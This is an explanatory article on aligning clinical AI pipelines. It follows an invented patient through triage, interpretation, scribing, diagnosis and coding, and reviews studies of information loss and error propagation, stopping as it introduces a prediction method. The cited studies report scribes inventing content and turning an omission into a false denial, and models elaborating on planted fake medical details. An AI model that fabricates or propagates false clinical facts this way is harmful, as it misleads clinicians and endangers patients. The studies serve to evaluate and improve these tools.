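# Aligning clinical AI pipelines in which no single model sees the whole decision

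## How is one clinical decision divided among models and people?

A clinical decision is a judgement about what is wrong with a patient and what to do about it. Doctors have long shared such decisions with nurses, interpreters, laboratories and specialists, and hospitals have used software to calculate risk scores for decades. Machine-learning models now perform more of the steps involved. One model may rank callers by urgency, another draft the consultation note, another suggest diagnoses and another pick the billing codes. Different companies often sell these tools to different departments, and no single tool receives all the information relevant to the case.

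This raises a problem of alignment. AI researchers usually call a single system aligned if it does what the people relying on it want and need. Here the term applies to a whole chain of models and people, which is aligned with a patient if together they act in her interests and according to her wishes. They may fail to do so even if each does its own part well.

### One patient, seven steps

Elena Pardo, an invented patient, is 74 and speaks Spanish and very little English. She takes an anticoagulant, a drug that keeps blood from clotting. For three days she has been short of breath on the stairs, and her stools have turned black. She wants to avoid a hospital admission because she looks after her husband, who cannot manage alone.

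These facts are more informative together than separately. Breathlessness at 74 has many possible causes, many of them in the heart or lungs. Black stools can be harmless (iron tablets cause them), but in someone on an anticoagulant they suggest bleeding from the stomach or upper bowel, and blood loss could itself explain the breathlessness. A clinician who knew only about the breathlessness might suspect a clot in the lung, which doctors treat with anticoagulants, and those drugs make bleeding worse. Her wish to stay at home changes what a good plan looks like, though it does not settle the matter, since a bleed can kill her. A good plan might include tests the same day, someone to sit with her husband, and a frank talk about the risk of going home.

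Mrs Pardo rings her clinic. An automated telephone triage tool with a Spanish menu asks her a fixed series of questions about her main complaint, breathlessness, and gives her a same-day appointment. At the clinic, a human interpreter joins by video. An ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, works from the English side of the conversation. A diagnostic model reads the draft note, her vital signs and her blood results, and returns a ranked list of possible causes. A recommendation tool takes the top of that list, checks it against her medicines, and proposes tests, drug changes and a place of care. The diagnostic model and the recommendation tool are both clinical decision support, which is software that offers a clinician a diagnosis, warning or recommendation about a particular patient. A coding tool turns the note into billing codes. The clinician,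 who has talked to Mrs Pardo and examined her, corrects the note, accepts or rejects the proposals, and signs.

The table shows this chain with illustrative entries, because products differ in how much of the record they can read and clinics differ in what they count.

| Component | What reaches it | What does not reach it | What its score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone triage tool | Age, main complaint, answers to fixed questions | Anything outside the questions: here, the black stools and the husband | Urgent cases caught; length of call |
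| Interpreter | Everything anyone says aloud, in both languages | The medical record, the test results, the draft note | Accuracy of interpretation; waiting time for a session |
| Ambient scribe | The sound of the consultation | Gestures, and examination findings that nobody speaks aloud | Documentation time; note quality; clinicians' satisfaction |
| Diagnostic model | Draft note, vital signs, blood results | The conversation itself, and whatever the note omits | Agreement with the confirmed diagnosis in past cases |
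| Recommendation tool | Leading diagnosis, medication list, guidelines | The doubt behind the diagnosis; her reason for wanting to go home | Agreement with guidelines; share of proposals that clinicians accept |
| Coding tool | Finished note, payers' rules | The patient, and any fact that nobody wrote down | Agreement with human coders; claims paid |
| Clinician | The patient, the record, the tools' outputs | Most of the telephone call; how each tool reached its output | Patients seen; notes finished on time; quality indicators |

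Mrs Pardo's wish to avoid admission reaches the interpreter, the scribe and the clinician as speech. Later steps receive it only to the extent that the note records it, and nothing in the last column depends on it. The clinician sees more than any other person or model, though the tools produced much of that information.

Of the entries in the last column, the scribe's has the most published evidence. The American Hospital Association's *6 Health Systems Enhancing Care Delivery with Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) describes a study at five academic medical centres that tracked time in the electronic record, time spent on documentation, and the number of visits per week. Researchers at Emory University, in *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), observed that most evidence on scribes concerns short-term outcomes for clinicians, such as after-hours work and perceived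 burden, and called for studies of care quality and patient outcomes. A hospital study, *Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters* (September 2026), assessed note quality and patients' experience as well as documentation time, but patients' experience of an encounter is not a measure of their later health.

### Terms

Each row of the table describes a *component*, which is one model, tool or person that performs one step of a clinical decision. Components form a *pipeline* when the output of one becomes the input of the next. A *handoff* is the point where one component passes information to another. Handoffs don't always follow a single sequence. For instance, the clinician receives information from nearly every other component and directly from the patient.

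The *end-to-end outcome* is what happens to the patient after the whole chain has run. For Mrs Pardo, that means whether someone finds the cause of her symptoms in time, whether the treatment harms her, and whether her husband has care in the meantime. A component's score is usually a *proxy*, a measurable substitute for what matters. For example, the note's completeness is a proxy for whether the next reader can use it to treat her properly.

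A *value failure* is a result that goes against the patient's interests or wishes even though every component met its own target. Suppose the triage tool assigns the right urgency, the interpreter translates every sentence accurately, the note passes its quality check, the recommendation follows the guideline for gastrointestinal bleeding, and the codes are correct. Mrs Pardo has been admitted to hospital by evening, but nobody has asked who is with her husband. An auditor who checked each component separately would find nothing to correct. In an ordinary error, by contrast, a component misses its own target, as when a scribe's draft names the wrong drug.

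A patient's interests and wishes can also conflict. If Mrs Pardo is bleeding heavily, her interest in surviving is a reason to admit her, even though she wants to avoid admission. An aligned chain does not have to grant her wish, but it must present both the danger and the wish to her and her clinician when they decide, in a form both can understand. She may still refuse admission once she understands the risk.

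### Chains that the health record holds together

Most chains in use today resemble Mrs Pardo's. A hospital or clinic buys its tools separately. The electronic health record links them, as do the people who read one tool's output and act on it or type it into the next. *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (Dhar, Singh and Manikonda, 2026) describes most hospital AI as isolated "point solutions". In its example, radiology installs an image-reading model, the emergency department a triage score, operations a scheduling tool and the billing office a coding assistant, each with its own data feed and oversight rules. Dhar, Singh and Manikonda all work for Instil-IT, a Hyderabad company that developed the integrated platform they propose instead, so they have a reason to portray the present arrangement unfavourably.

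Other evidence points the same way, though. The Emory researchers counted twelve scribe applications in the marketplace that Epic, the largest US vendor of electronic health records, runs for outside software. In England, the Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* found that, scribes aside, AI use in general practice seems to depend heavily on policies that individual practices and regional health boards write for themselves, and on local staff willing to test tools. Under those conditions, a chain can form without anyone designing it.

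Scribes have the best adoption figures of any component. Doximity, a US online network for doctors, found that 29% of the physicians it surveyed in January 2026 used voice-based documentation tools such as scribes, up from 20% the previous April. In a Queen Mary University of London survey of 598 UK general practitioners, 40% currently used a scribe and another 23% had used one in the past, according to Barts Charity's *4 in 10 GPs use AI scribes despite concerns* (2026). Current users ran the scribe in 60% of their consultations on average. If they see about as many patients as their colleagues do, a scribe is present in roughly a quarter of GP consultations.

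Adoption figures for institutions are higher but less informative. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* reports that 62.6% of US hospitals on Epic's record system had adopted a scribe by June 2025, but this includes every hospital whose parent health system had installed a scribe or was still installing one. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) shows how far adoption can exceed use. An academic health system offered a scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians on a single day in January 2025, and ten weeks later they used it for 20.1% of visit notes. Whether Mrs Pardo's chain includes a scribe may therefore depend on which doctor is on duty, and a hospital that wanted to test its chain would have to choose which version to test.

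For the other components the fullest source is the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February and relied on their own reports. Over 80% used AI in their work. The average respondent had 2.3 uses for it, against 1.1 in 2023, so a typical doctor now meets AI at more than one step, although the survey does not establish whether one tool's output feeds another. O'Reilly (2026), in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, gives the breakdown:

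- 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care
- 30% to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes
- 28% to document billing codes, charts or visit notes
- 18% for translation
- 17% for help with diagnosis

The two accounts of this survey differ on the headline number. TechTarget (2026) reported 2,051 respondents, of whom 72% used AI. Both accounts give the same average of 2.3 uses and the same share for each of the leading uses, so those figures are safer to rely on.

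AI has evidently changed paperwork faster than diagnosis, but the gap may be closing. In November, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) covered a newer survey, which found that physicians' use of AI had surged during the year and that many now used it when making clinical decisions. Telephone triage is not among the leading uses in O'Reilly's breakdown, but a poll of doctors is a poor way to measure a tool that is used before any doctor has met the patient.

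### Chains of agents under an orchestrator

In the other kind of chain, a designer sets up language-model agents to pass work to one another under an orchestrator. An agent is a program that uses a language model to plan several steps, call other software and adjust to the results. The orchestrator is a program that selects the next agent to run and gives it the earlier agents' outputs.

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 300 studies, mostly on medical imaging, defines clinical agents as systems that never directly observe the patient's underlying condition. An agent estimates that condition from images, earlier reports and the outputs of other tools, and revises its estimate as more evidence arrives. So when agents work in a chain, one agent's estimate becomes part of the next agent's evidence.

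Zhu and colleagues also sort medical agents by autonomy. At the assisted level, an agent answers requests and a clinician confirms every decision. At the cooperative level, an agent breaks a task into parts and calls tools on its own initiative, while the clinician reviews its output before acting and can override it. At the fully autonomous level, an agent would run a whole workflow and call for a human only in exceptional cases. Zhu and colleagues place multi-agent diagnostic pipelines at the cooperative level and find that no current system fully reaches the autonomous level. Evidence on agents at every level remains thin. Ardic (2026) reviewed the field in November and found mainly technical validation studies, proofs of concept and conceptual frameworks, with relatively little prospective evaluation in routine care.

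The platform that Dhar and colleagues propose is a useful example because they spell out a full sequence. When a patient arrives in the emergency department, seven agents run in turn:

1. a triage agent estimates how acutely ill the patient is
2. a bed agent assigns a place
3. an imaging agent orders scans
4. a laboratory agent tracks specimens
5. a documentation agent writes the note
6. a coding agent checks the note against billing rules
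7. a claims agent submits the bill to the payer

The orchestrator tracks the visit, makes each agent's output available to later agents, enforces data access rules, and logs every decision for audit. None of the seven agents makes a diagnosis or recommends a treatment, and two of them deal with payment. The paper lists age, sex, chronic conditions, earlier emergency visits and vital signs as the triage model's inputs. These do not include Mrs Pardo's black stools, her anticoagulant or her husband.

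Dhar and colleagues tested the triage model on synthetic patients, which are computer-generated records that imitate real ones. The model flagged 61.5% of the high-risk patients (its sensitivity), and 76.3% of the patients it flagged were high-risk. About 30% of the synthetic patients were high-risk, so for every 1,000 patients, the model caught about 185 of roughly 300 high-risk cases, missed about 115, and raised nearly 60 false alarms. Dhar and colleagues judge this performance fit for a pilot in support of nurses, but it looks much less adequate for the first step in a sequence, with six more agents to follow.

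Most of the other measurements concern speed and paperwork. The paper reports that coordinating a bed took 21 minutes instead of 48, that a discharge summary took 135 minutes instead of 195, and that clinicians saved an average of 4.2 hours of documentation a week. It also scores the platform's coverage of privacy and safety rules, at 95% for the main US standard on the security of health data. It is hard to tell how much of this comes from real wards, because the abstract describes "simulated" reductions on a synthetic dataset while the results section describes an 18-month pilot in live hospitals. The paper also contains arithmetic errors. For example, it lists a fall in the time taken to order imaging from 32 minutes to 19 as a 7% saving, when it is about 41%.

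Dhar and colleagues did not measure patient outcomes or whether one agent's mistake misled later agents, for instance whether a patient whom the triage model wrongly rated low-risk then waited longer for a bed or went without a scan. Their closest test was of a "critic" agent that checked discharge summaries for clinical coherence, matching billing codes and a complete list of medicines. With the critic in place, the rate of summaries needing substantial correction by a clinician fell by 42%. That result concerns the quality of one document near the end of the visit, and a summary can be coherent and complete even if it relies on a wrong triage score.

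## What gets lost or invented when one component hands over to the next?

The diagnostic model works from the scribe's draft note. If the scribe leaves out Mrs Pardo's black stools, a better diagnostic model will not help, because nothing in the note distinguishes her from a patient whose stools are normal.

Information theory, the mathematical study of communication, has a theorem about this, the *data-processing inequality*. Let P be the patient's true condition, C the consultation, N the note and D the diagnostic model's output, and suppose that each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it:

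P → C → N → D

Write I(P; N) for the mutual information between condition and note, which is the amount by which reading the note reduces uncertainty about the condition. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. The theorem is that

I(P; D) ≤ I(P; N) ≤ I(P; C)

Each step can preserve or destroy information about the patient, but cannot add any. The proof totals the information that the note N and the model's output D together give about the patient P, in two ways. The first starts with N and adds whatever D gives beyond it, which is nothing, since the model computed D from N alone. The second starts with D and adds whatever N gives beyond it. The two totals must be equal, so I(P; N) = I(P; D) + I(P; N | D), where the last term is what someone who already had the output would still learn about the patient from the note. That term can't be negative, so I(P; D) can't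 exceed I(P; N).

Mrs Pardo's chain only partly meets the theorem's condition, because the diagnostic model also receives her blood results. A low haemoglobin could point to bleeding even if the note does not mention it, so the limit applies to the note and the results taken together. Medical knowledge does not lift the limit, since a model may have learned how often patients on anticoagulants bleed, but not whether this patient's stools are black. Asking her again lifts it because her answer is a new path from the patient to the decision. The theorem does not cover usefulness. A hurried reader may do better with a short note than with a recording of the whole visit, even though the recording contains more information.

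### Gaps that nobody can see

The effect of missing information depends largely on whether the next component can detect that it is missing. Suppose that half of 1,000 patients are bleeding and, for simplicity, that all the bleeding patients have black stools and none of the others do. A scribe omits any mention of black stools, present or absent, from one note in five, at random.

If every note has a line for stool colour, a missing answer appears as a blank, so a clinician can see which patients to ask again. If the line is blank for 200 of 1,000 patients, a model that reads only the notes gets the other 800 right and can do no better than guess about the 200, so on average it is right about 900. The notes carry 0.8 bits of information per patient about bleeding instead of 1.

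Free-text notes often mention a symptom only when the patient has it. The notes of 100 bleeding patients then omit black stools and look exactly like the notes of the 500 patients who are not bleeding. The best guess for all 600 is "no bleed", which again gives 900 right answers, but all 100 mistakes are now missed bleeds, and finding them would mean going back to 600 patients. The information falls to about 0.61 bits, although the scribe forgot no more often than before.

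A contradiction in a note is easier to catch than an omission because both conflicting statements are on the page. If one line records black stools and another records no sign of bleeding, a careful reader or a fairly simple program can compare them. To notice an omission, the reader needs some independent reason to expect the missing fact. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI at Columbia University's nursing school, made a similar point in an interview carried by The Hospitalist. Topaz argued that omissions are harder to spot than fabrications because the rest of the note still reads coherently, and scribes tend to fill gaps with plausible wording that hides them.

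### An interpreter's errors in the note

Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, 2026) tested a handoff that Mrs Pardo's chain contains. They scripted five medical encounters in Spanish and English with 20 planted interpreter errors (nine omissions, seven substitutions and four additions). Half of the errors distorted what the patient or a child's caregiver said, and half what the clinician said. Three medical students, all native Spanish speakers, acted as patient, clinician and interpreter. In August 2025, the researchers played the recordings to two commercial scribes. Vendor A's product explicitly supported Spanish, while vendor B's used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Two investigators read every note and judged whether each error had entered it, agreeing on 39 of 40 judgements.

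Vendor A's scribe carried 11 of the 20 errors (55%) into the note, and vendor B's carried 12 (60%). The stricter count in the table leaves out a few disputed cases.

| Interpreter's errors | Vendor A | Vendor B | Vendor A, stricter count | Vendor B, stricter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 11 | 12 | 9 | 11 |
| 9 omissions | 6 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| 7 substitutions | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 additions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
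| 10 in the patient's speech | 8 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| 10 in the clinician's speech | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

One of the disputed cases resembles Mrs Pardo's visit. The clinician asked whether the patient had noticed black stools or bright red blood. The interpreter asked only about bright red blood, and the patient answered no. Both scribes wrote that the patient denied both. The interpreter's omission had become a false denial in the note, which gives the next reader less reason to ask about black stools than if the note hadn't mentioned them. Rabotin and colleagues suspect that the scribes matched the patient's answer to the clinician's English question instead of the question the interpreter asked.

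They counted this as propagation because the interpreter's mistake changed the note, but one could equally call it the scribe's invention. The same is true of a case in which a patient reported not hearing well, the interpreter dropped the remark, and vendor A's scribe wrote "no other hearing problems". Excluding such unsupported denials lowers the overall rates to 45% and 55%.

Both scribes could pick up the Spanish as well as the interpreter's English, so they could record details the interpreter omitted. Vendor A's scribe recorded a child's wheezing and the yellow crust on a rash, both of which the interpreter had left out, but Vendor B's missed both. The researchers examined only the finished notes, so they could not tell whether the software had failed to transcribe the Spanish or had transcribed it and discarded it in favour of the English.

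The low figures for the clinician's speech don't rule out harm to the patient. In one encounter the clinician advised two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, but the interpreter told the patient every four hours. Both scribes wrote six, so the study rightly counts this as an error that did not enter the note. Two such tablets contain a gram of paracetamol, so taking them every four hours could reach six grams a day, above the usual adult maximum of four. Anyone who checked the note afterwards would find the correct instruction and no sign that the patient had been given a different one.

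Twenty scripted errors can show that this kind of failure happens, but they give little idea how often. They were not a random sample of interpreters' mistakes, and even if they had been, 11 out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. A difference of one error between the vendors is too small to show that either is better. The test used recorded audio. Vendors also update their models often and without notice, so today's versions may do better or worse.

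### How often scribes drop or invent facts

In ordinary visits without an interpreter, omissions are still the most common problem. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 doctors used a scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024. The doctors rated 356 drafts for errors and for the harm each error could do if left uncorrected. They found omissions in 18% of drafts, invented content in 11.5%, and real remarks that the scribe wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%.

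Most of these errors were minor, but 5.3% of drafts contained at least one that the doctor thought could cause serious harm. A doctor who used the scribe for 20 visits a day would see about one such draft a day. Inventions were rarer than omissions but more often dangerous. Of the 41 drafts with invented content, 9 got one of the two highest severity ratings, compared with 7 of the 64 with omissions. One of the serious omissions was a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. A missed discussion of home safety and assisted living, the kind of information Mrs Pardo's plan depends on, got a middling rating.

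The true omission rate may be higher. The doctors had volunteered for the pilot, and they rated notes of their own visits, typically about four hours later. If the scribe left out a remark that the doctor had forgotten by then, the omission went uncounted.

Human note takers did better than AI scribes in a Veterans Health Administration study by Ashok Reddy and colleagues, which HealthDay (2026) reported in April. The researchers gave recordings of five acted primary care cases to 11 scribe products and 18 people. Thirty raters, who did not know which notes were written by people, scored each note on ten qualities, for a maximum of 50 points. People scored higher on all five cases, with the widest gap on acute low back pain (43.8 points against 20.3). The products fell furthest behind on thoroughness, by 1.23 points on a five-point scale, which fits the finding that omissions are their main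 weakness. Background noise and a clinician's face mask widened the gap, according to The Hospitalist. However, the human note takers were not working in a busy clinic, and the raters scored the products' raw drafts, which a clinician can correct before signing in practice.

How much those corrections help is uncertain. Doctors in the Davis pilot made no changes to 14.9% of the notes that had editing data. This may not have been careless, since about two-thirds of the rated drafts had nothing wrong with them. A pilot on 100 hospital admissions at NYU Langone Health is more worrying. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, residents changed less of the AI-written summaries than of the physician-written ones, although senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI-written ones. Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan (2026) raise a similar concern in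 *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, which analyses clinicians' Reddit posts. The clinicians reported that whether anyone caught an error depended on time pressure, rigid templates, billing demands and how well the scribe connected to the record. Anonymous posts can suggest such causes but can't be used to estimate rates.

A tool that summarises a patient's record has far more to leave out than one that summarises a conversation. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes an August preprint in which Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated a summary tool inside Epic's record system at seven hospitals. Across 706 summaries, the tool drew on an average of 5.8% of the patient's available notes. An automated detector split the summaries into small factual units and flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units as hallucinated.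 When the tool summarised the same case twice, the two versions had the same meaning only 37.9% of the time.

Yesil Science treats every flagged unit as a fabrication, which is too strong. The researchers checked the final detector against physicians on just five summaries, containing 295 units, and the two disagreed on about 3% of them. If all those disagreements were false alarms and the five summaries were typical, the true rate would be nearer 9%. A low share of notes isn't necessarily a fault either, because hospital records are very repetitive. The inconsistency between versions is harder to excuse, because the facts available to the next reader depend partly on which version the tool happened to produce.

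Other hospital summaries have shown a different balance of errors. In a Stanford pilot that epocrates covered, missing information was again the most common problem, at 25%, followed by factual mistakes at 20%, while invented content was rare at 2%. Some of the missing information concerned events after the software wrote its overnight draft, some was in laboratory and pathology data outside the notes, and some was left out because the model had not identified it as important. Only the last of these is a weakness of the model itself, so a better model would not recover information that was missing from its input.

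Personal circumstances may be especially easy to lose. *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* compared AI summaries with human-written ones meant to capture what matters to the patient, and found current models poorly equipped to convey personal, emotional and value-based information. The paper suggests this may be because the models were trained mostly on biomedical text. If so, the scribe's summary is more likely to mention Mrs Pardo's anticoagulant than her husband.

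Doctors also omit and invent things. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers: LLM-Produced Discharge Summaries Comparable to MD-Produced Ones* covers a study of 100 hospital stays. The model's narratives had more omissions and inaccuracies than the physicians', but both were equally likely to contain statements that the notes did not support. The researchers suggest that the physicians either misremembered or had information that nobody had yet written down. In the second case, the statement could be true and valuable. A model working from the notes alone has no such information, so equal rates of unsupported statements do not make the two equally reliable.

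### More symptoms recorded, fewer interventions

A fact can also be recorded in the note without changing what happens next. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use*, which appeared in *JAMA Psychiatry* in 2026, examined 20,302 notes from annual primary care visits at the Massachusetts General and Brigham and Women's hospital systems. The researchers matched visits that used an ambient scribe with visits that used a human scribe, visits without a scribe from the same period, and visits from before ambient scribes were introduced. They used GPT-4o to estimate from each note how strongly the patient showed symptoms in six areas of mental functioning.

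The AI-scribed notes contained more symptoms in all six areas, but AI-scribed visits had lower odds of an intervention (a referral, a new diagnosis or an antidepressant prescription) than unscribed visits from the same period. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.95). At that ratio, if 20% of unscribed visits led to an intervention, about 17% of AI-scribed visits would. For human scribes, the ratio was 0.97, with an interval (0.85 to 1.11) that included no difference.

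Perhaps the AI scribe made doctors less likely to act on the symptoms they heard. Typing "low mood, poor sleep" makes a doctor think about the words for a moment, which skimming a finished draft may not do, and a long note can make an important symptom hard to spot among trivial ones. The result for human scribes is weak evidence against this explanation, since they also spare the doctor the typing. But the two confidence intervals overlap, and human scribes may be better at leaving out trivial details.

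The scribed and unscribed visits may also have differed from the start. The study was retrospective, so nobody assigned scribes at random, and matching on recorded characteristics cannot remove every difference. Doctors who like new software may prescribe fewer antidepressants with or without a scribe. Doctors may also switch the scribe off when a patient starts to talk about something painful, which would put the visits most likely to end in a referral in the unscribed group.

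The numbers may also reflect how symptoms and care were recorded. A scribe may write down mild symptoms that a doctor would have left out, so the scribed patients were not necessarily sicker, and GPT-4o may find more symptoms in prose that another language model wrote. Any comparison that holds recorded symptoms equal would then make scribed patients look undertreated. Doctors who were free to listen may also have settled more problems by talking, but reassurance or an agreement to talk again in a month does not count as an intervention. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to assign scribes at random, measure symptoms independently of the note, and track whether patients recovered.

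### Between a patient and a chatbot

A patient who consults a language model about her symptoms performs two handoffs, first describing the symptoms to the model and then using its answer to decide what to do. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured the loss at both. They randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each participant received up to two of ten scenarios prepared with doctors, chose a level of care from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind the choice.

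When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

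Information was lost in both directions between participants and models, but more was lost from model to participant. When participants supplied the facts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and more symptoms came out later in only seven of those 16. Participants then dropped many of the models' correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists were 38.7% correct, hardly better than a random pick from those suggestions.

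Unlike a written note, a chatbot can ask for missing information, so the loss from person to model is partly a failure to ask. Doctors learn to interview patients because patients often can't tell which symptoms matter. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may well ask better questions. That would not by itself fix the loss from model to person, where the model had already produced the right answer and the person did not use it.

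Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their scores did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. So a test that replaces the patient with a model can miss most of what goes wrong at this handoff. But the human participants were also acting out illnesses they had only read about, and a frightened patient who can feel her own symptoms might describe them better or worse.

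A full description does not guarantee good advice either. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* discusses a test in which Ramaswamy and colleagues gave written cases to ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product. In more than half of the emergencies, ChatGPT Health advised seeking care within a day or two instead of at once. Its advice was more accurate when the case included vital signs or laboratory results, which a patient at home often can't supply.

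### False details in the next model's input

A later model may elaborate on a false statement in the note rather than challenge it. *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on 300 short cases, each containing one fabricated test, sign or condition. The fabrications included a blood test for "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign" (HealthDay, *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info*). The models elaborated on the false detail in 66% of their answers on average. A prompt designed to reduce such errors lowered this to 44%. Setting the models to give their most probable answer made no significant difference.

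A newer model was no more sceptical by default, but it responded much better to a warning. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, found that GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the planted detail in 65% of runs, against 53% for GPT-4o. With a single cautionary prompt, GPT-5's rate fell to 7.67%. GPT-5 could evidently question the detail, but the default instructions did not lead it to. Later models may behave differently. A hospital that adds such a warning should also measure whether it makes the model challenge true details.

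The form of a message also affects whether models accept errors in it. In a further study, researchers added one false recommendation to real hospital discharge notes, for instance that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus should drink cold milk to soothe it. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that several models accepted the advice. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that errors in discharge notes misled the models more often than errors in social media posts. (Mount Sinai's release mentions nine models, whereas Reuters and the University of Nebraska Medical Center give 20.) This is a concern in a clinical chain because a scribe rewrites everything it receives, including the mistakes, in the style of a clinical note.

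These experiments also set the models a comparatively easy task, because a model can learn from medical texts that no test for serum neurostatin exists and that cold milk does not treat a bleed. The false report in the interpreter study, that Mrs Pardo denied having black stools, was plausible and specific to her. A model could question it only by using other evidence, such as her blood results or the recording, or by having someone ask her again.

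## How do errors grow, shrink or cancel along the chain?

Suppose that four steps in Mrs Pardo's chain matter for catching a bleed: triage, the note, the diagnosis and the recommendation. A hospital tests each step separately on the same large group of ill patients, with a correct input each time. The diagnostic model keeps 90% of the patients on the right path, and each of the other steps keeps 95%. If the steps fail independently, so that a failure at one makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely, the probabilities multiply:

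0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

About 77 of every 100 ill patients get through. The chain loses 23, although no single step loses more than 10.

Separate pass rates do not show whether the failures are independent. Without that assumption, anywhere from 75 to 90 of the 100 patients could get through the whole chain. The lower limit comes from the *union bound*, the rule that the chance of at least one of several events cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. The steps lose 5, 5, 10 and 5 patients, so the chain can lose at most 25, and it loses that many only if no two steps fail on the same patient. The upper limit comes from the weakest step, the diagnostic model. It loses 10 patients, so at most 90 can get through, and exactly 90 do if every other failure falls on one of those 10.

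Real failures probably overlap, because some patients are difficult for every step. Overlap raises the total number of patients who get through but concentrates the harm. If 20 of the 100 patients need an interpreter, every failure falls on one of them, and the failures are independent within that group, then each of these 20 patients gets through all four steps with probability 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.75, or about 0.21.

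| How the failures overlap | Patients who get through, of 100 |
|---|---|
| No two steps fail on the same patient | 75 |
| Failures are independent | 77 |
| All failures fall on the 20 patients who need an interpreter | 84 |
| All failures fall on the 10 patients whom the diagnostic model loses | 90 |

In the third row, the chain does better overall than under independence, so a hospital that looked only at the total would prefer it. But it fails about 16 of the 20 patients who need an interpreter.

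The range widens as a chain gets longer. Ten steps that are each 95% accurate would handle about 60 of every 100 patients correctly if their failures were independent, but the true number could be anything from 50 to 95. A hospital can avoid this uncertainty by following the same patients through every step and testing each step only on those whom all earlier steps handled correctly. By the definition of conditional probability, the product of those rates is exactly the share of patients whom the whole chain handled correctly, whether or not the failures overlap. This requires linked records from every step, which hospitals that buy tools from separate vendors may not have.

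### When later steps repair earlier mistakes

The calculation above treats every loss as final, but a clinician may ask Mrs Pardo about her stools again and undo the scribe's omission. Let *f* be the chance that a step spoils a correct case and *r* the chance that it repairs a wrong one. If a share *e* of cases is wrong before the step, the share that is wrong afterwards is

e(1 − r) + (1 − e)f

Suppose each step makes a fraction *f* = 5% of correct cases wrong and corrects a fraction *r* = 20% of wrong ones. After four steps, a chain that starts with no errors has about 14% of cases wrong, and one that starts with 40% wrong has about 26% wrong. Both error rates are moving towards *f*/(*f* + *r*), which is 20%. The same components can therefore make a good input worse and a bad input better, so a finding that errors grow or shrink along a chain means little without the starting error rate.

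Researchers have studied how errors grow and are repaired mostly in chains of language-model agents doing non-clinical tasks. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (*Hallucination Cascade*, 2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general-knowledge topics, from the Roman Empire to vaccines. Each agent after the first received the original prompt and all earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer. The researchers split the answers into individual claims and scored them for hallucination from 0 to 1, partly by comparing them with reference facts and partly by using a language model as judge.

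In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Both can fall together because an agent can lower its hallucination score by removing claims as well as by correcting them. The later agent corrected or weakened a claim in 54.6% of the transitions from one agent to the next, and made it worse in 7.3%. In another 15.2%, it deleted the claim or "corrected" something that had been right. A clinical chain that behaved like this could produce notes with fewer hallucinations and still omit Mrs Pardo's black stools.

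The chain may explain less of the fall in hallucination scores than it appears to. GPT-5.3's average score over the whole experiment equals the average for the first position, and Llama 3's equals the score for the third position to six decimal places. Evidently GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama 3 always went third, so the scores could have fallen simply because Llama 3 hallucinates less than GPT-5.3. Revision probably does help somewhat, since one model revising its own answer scored 0.371, against 0.418 for a single unrevised answer. Separating the two effects would require shuffling the order of the models.

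### Predicting a chain from its agents

A hospital would want to know how a chain handles errors before patients depend on it. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes predicting this from measurements of the individual agents, using a model called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents).

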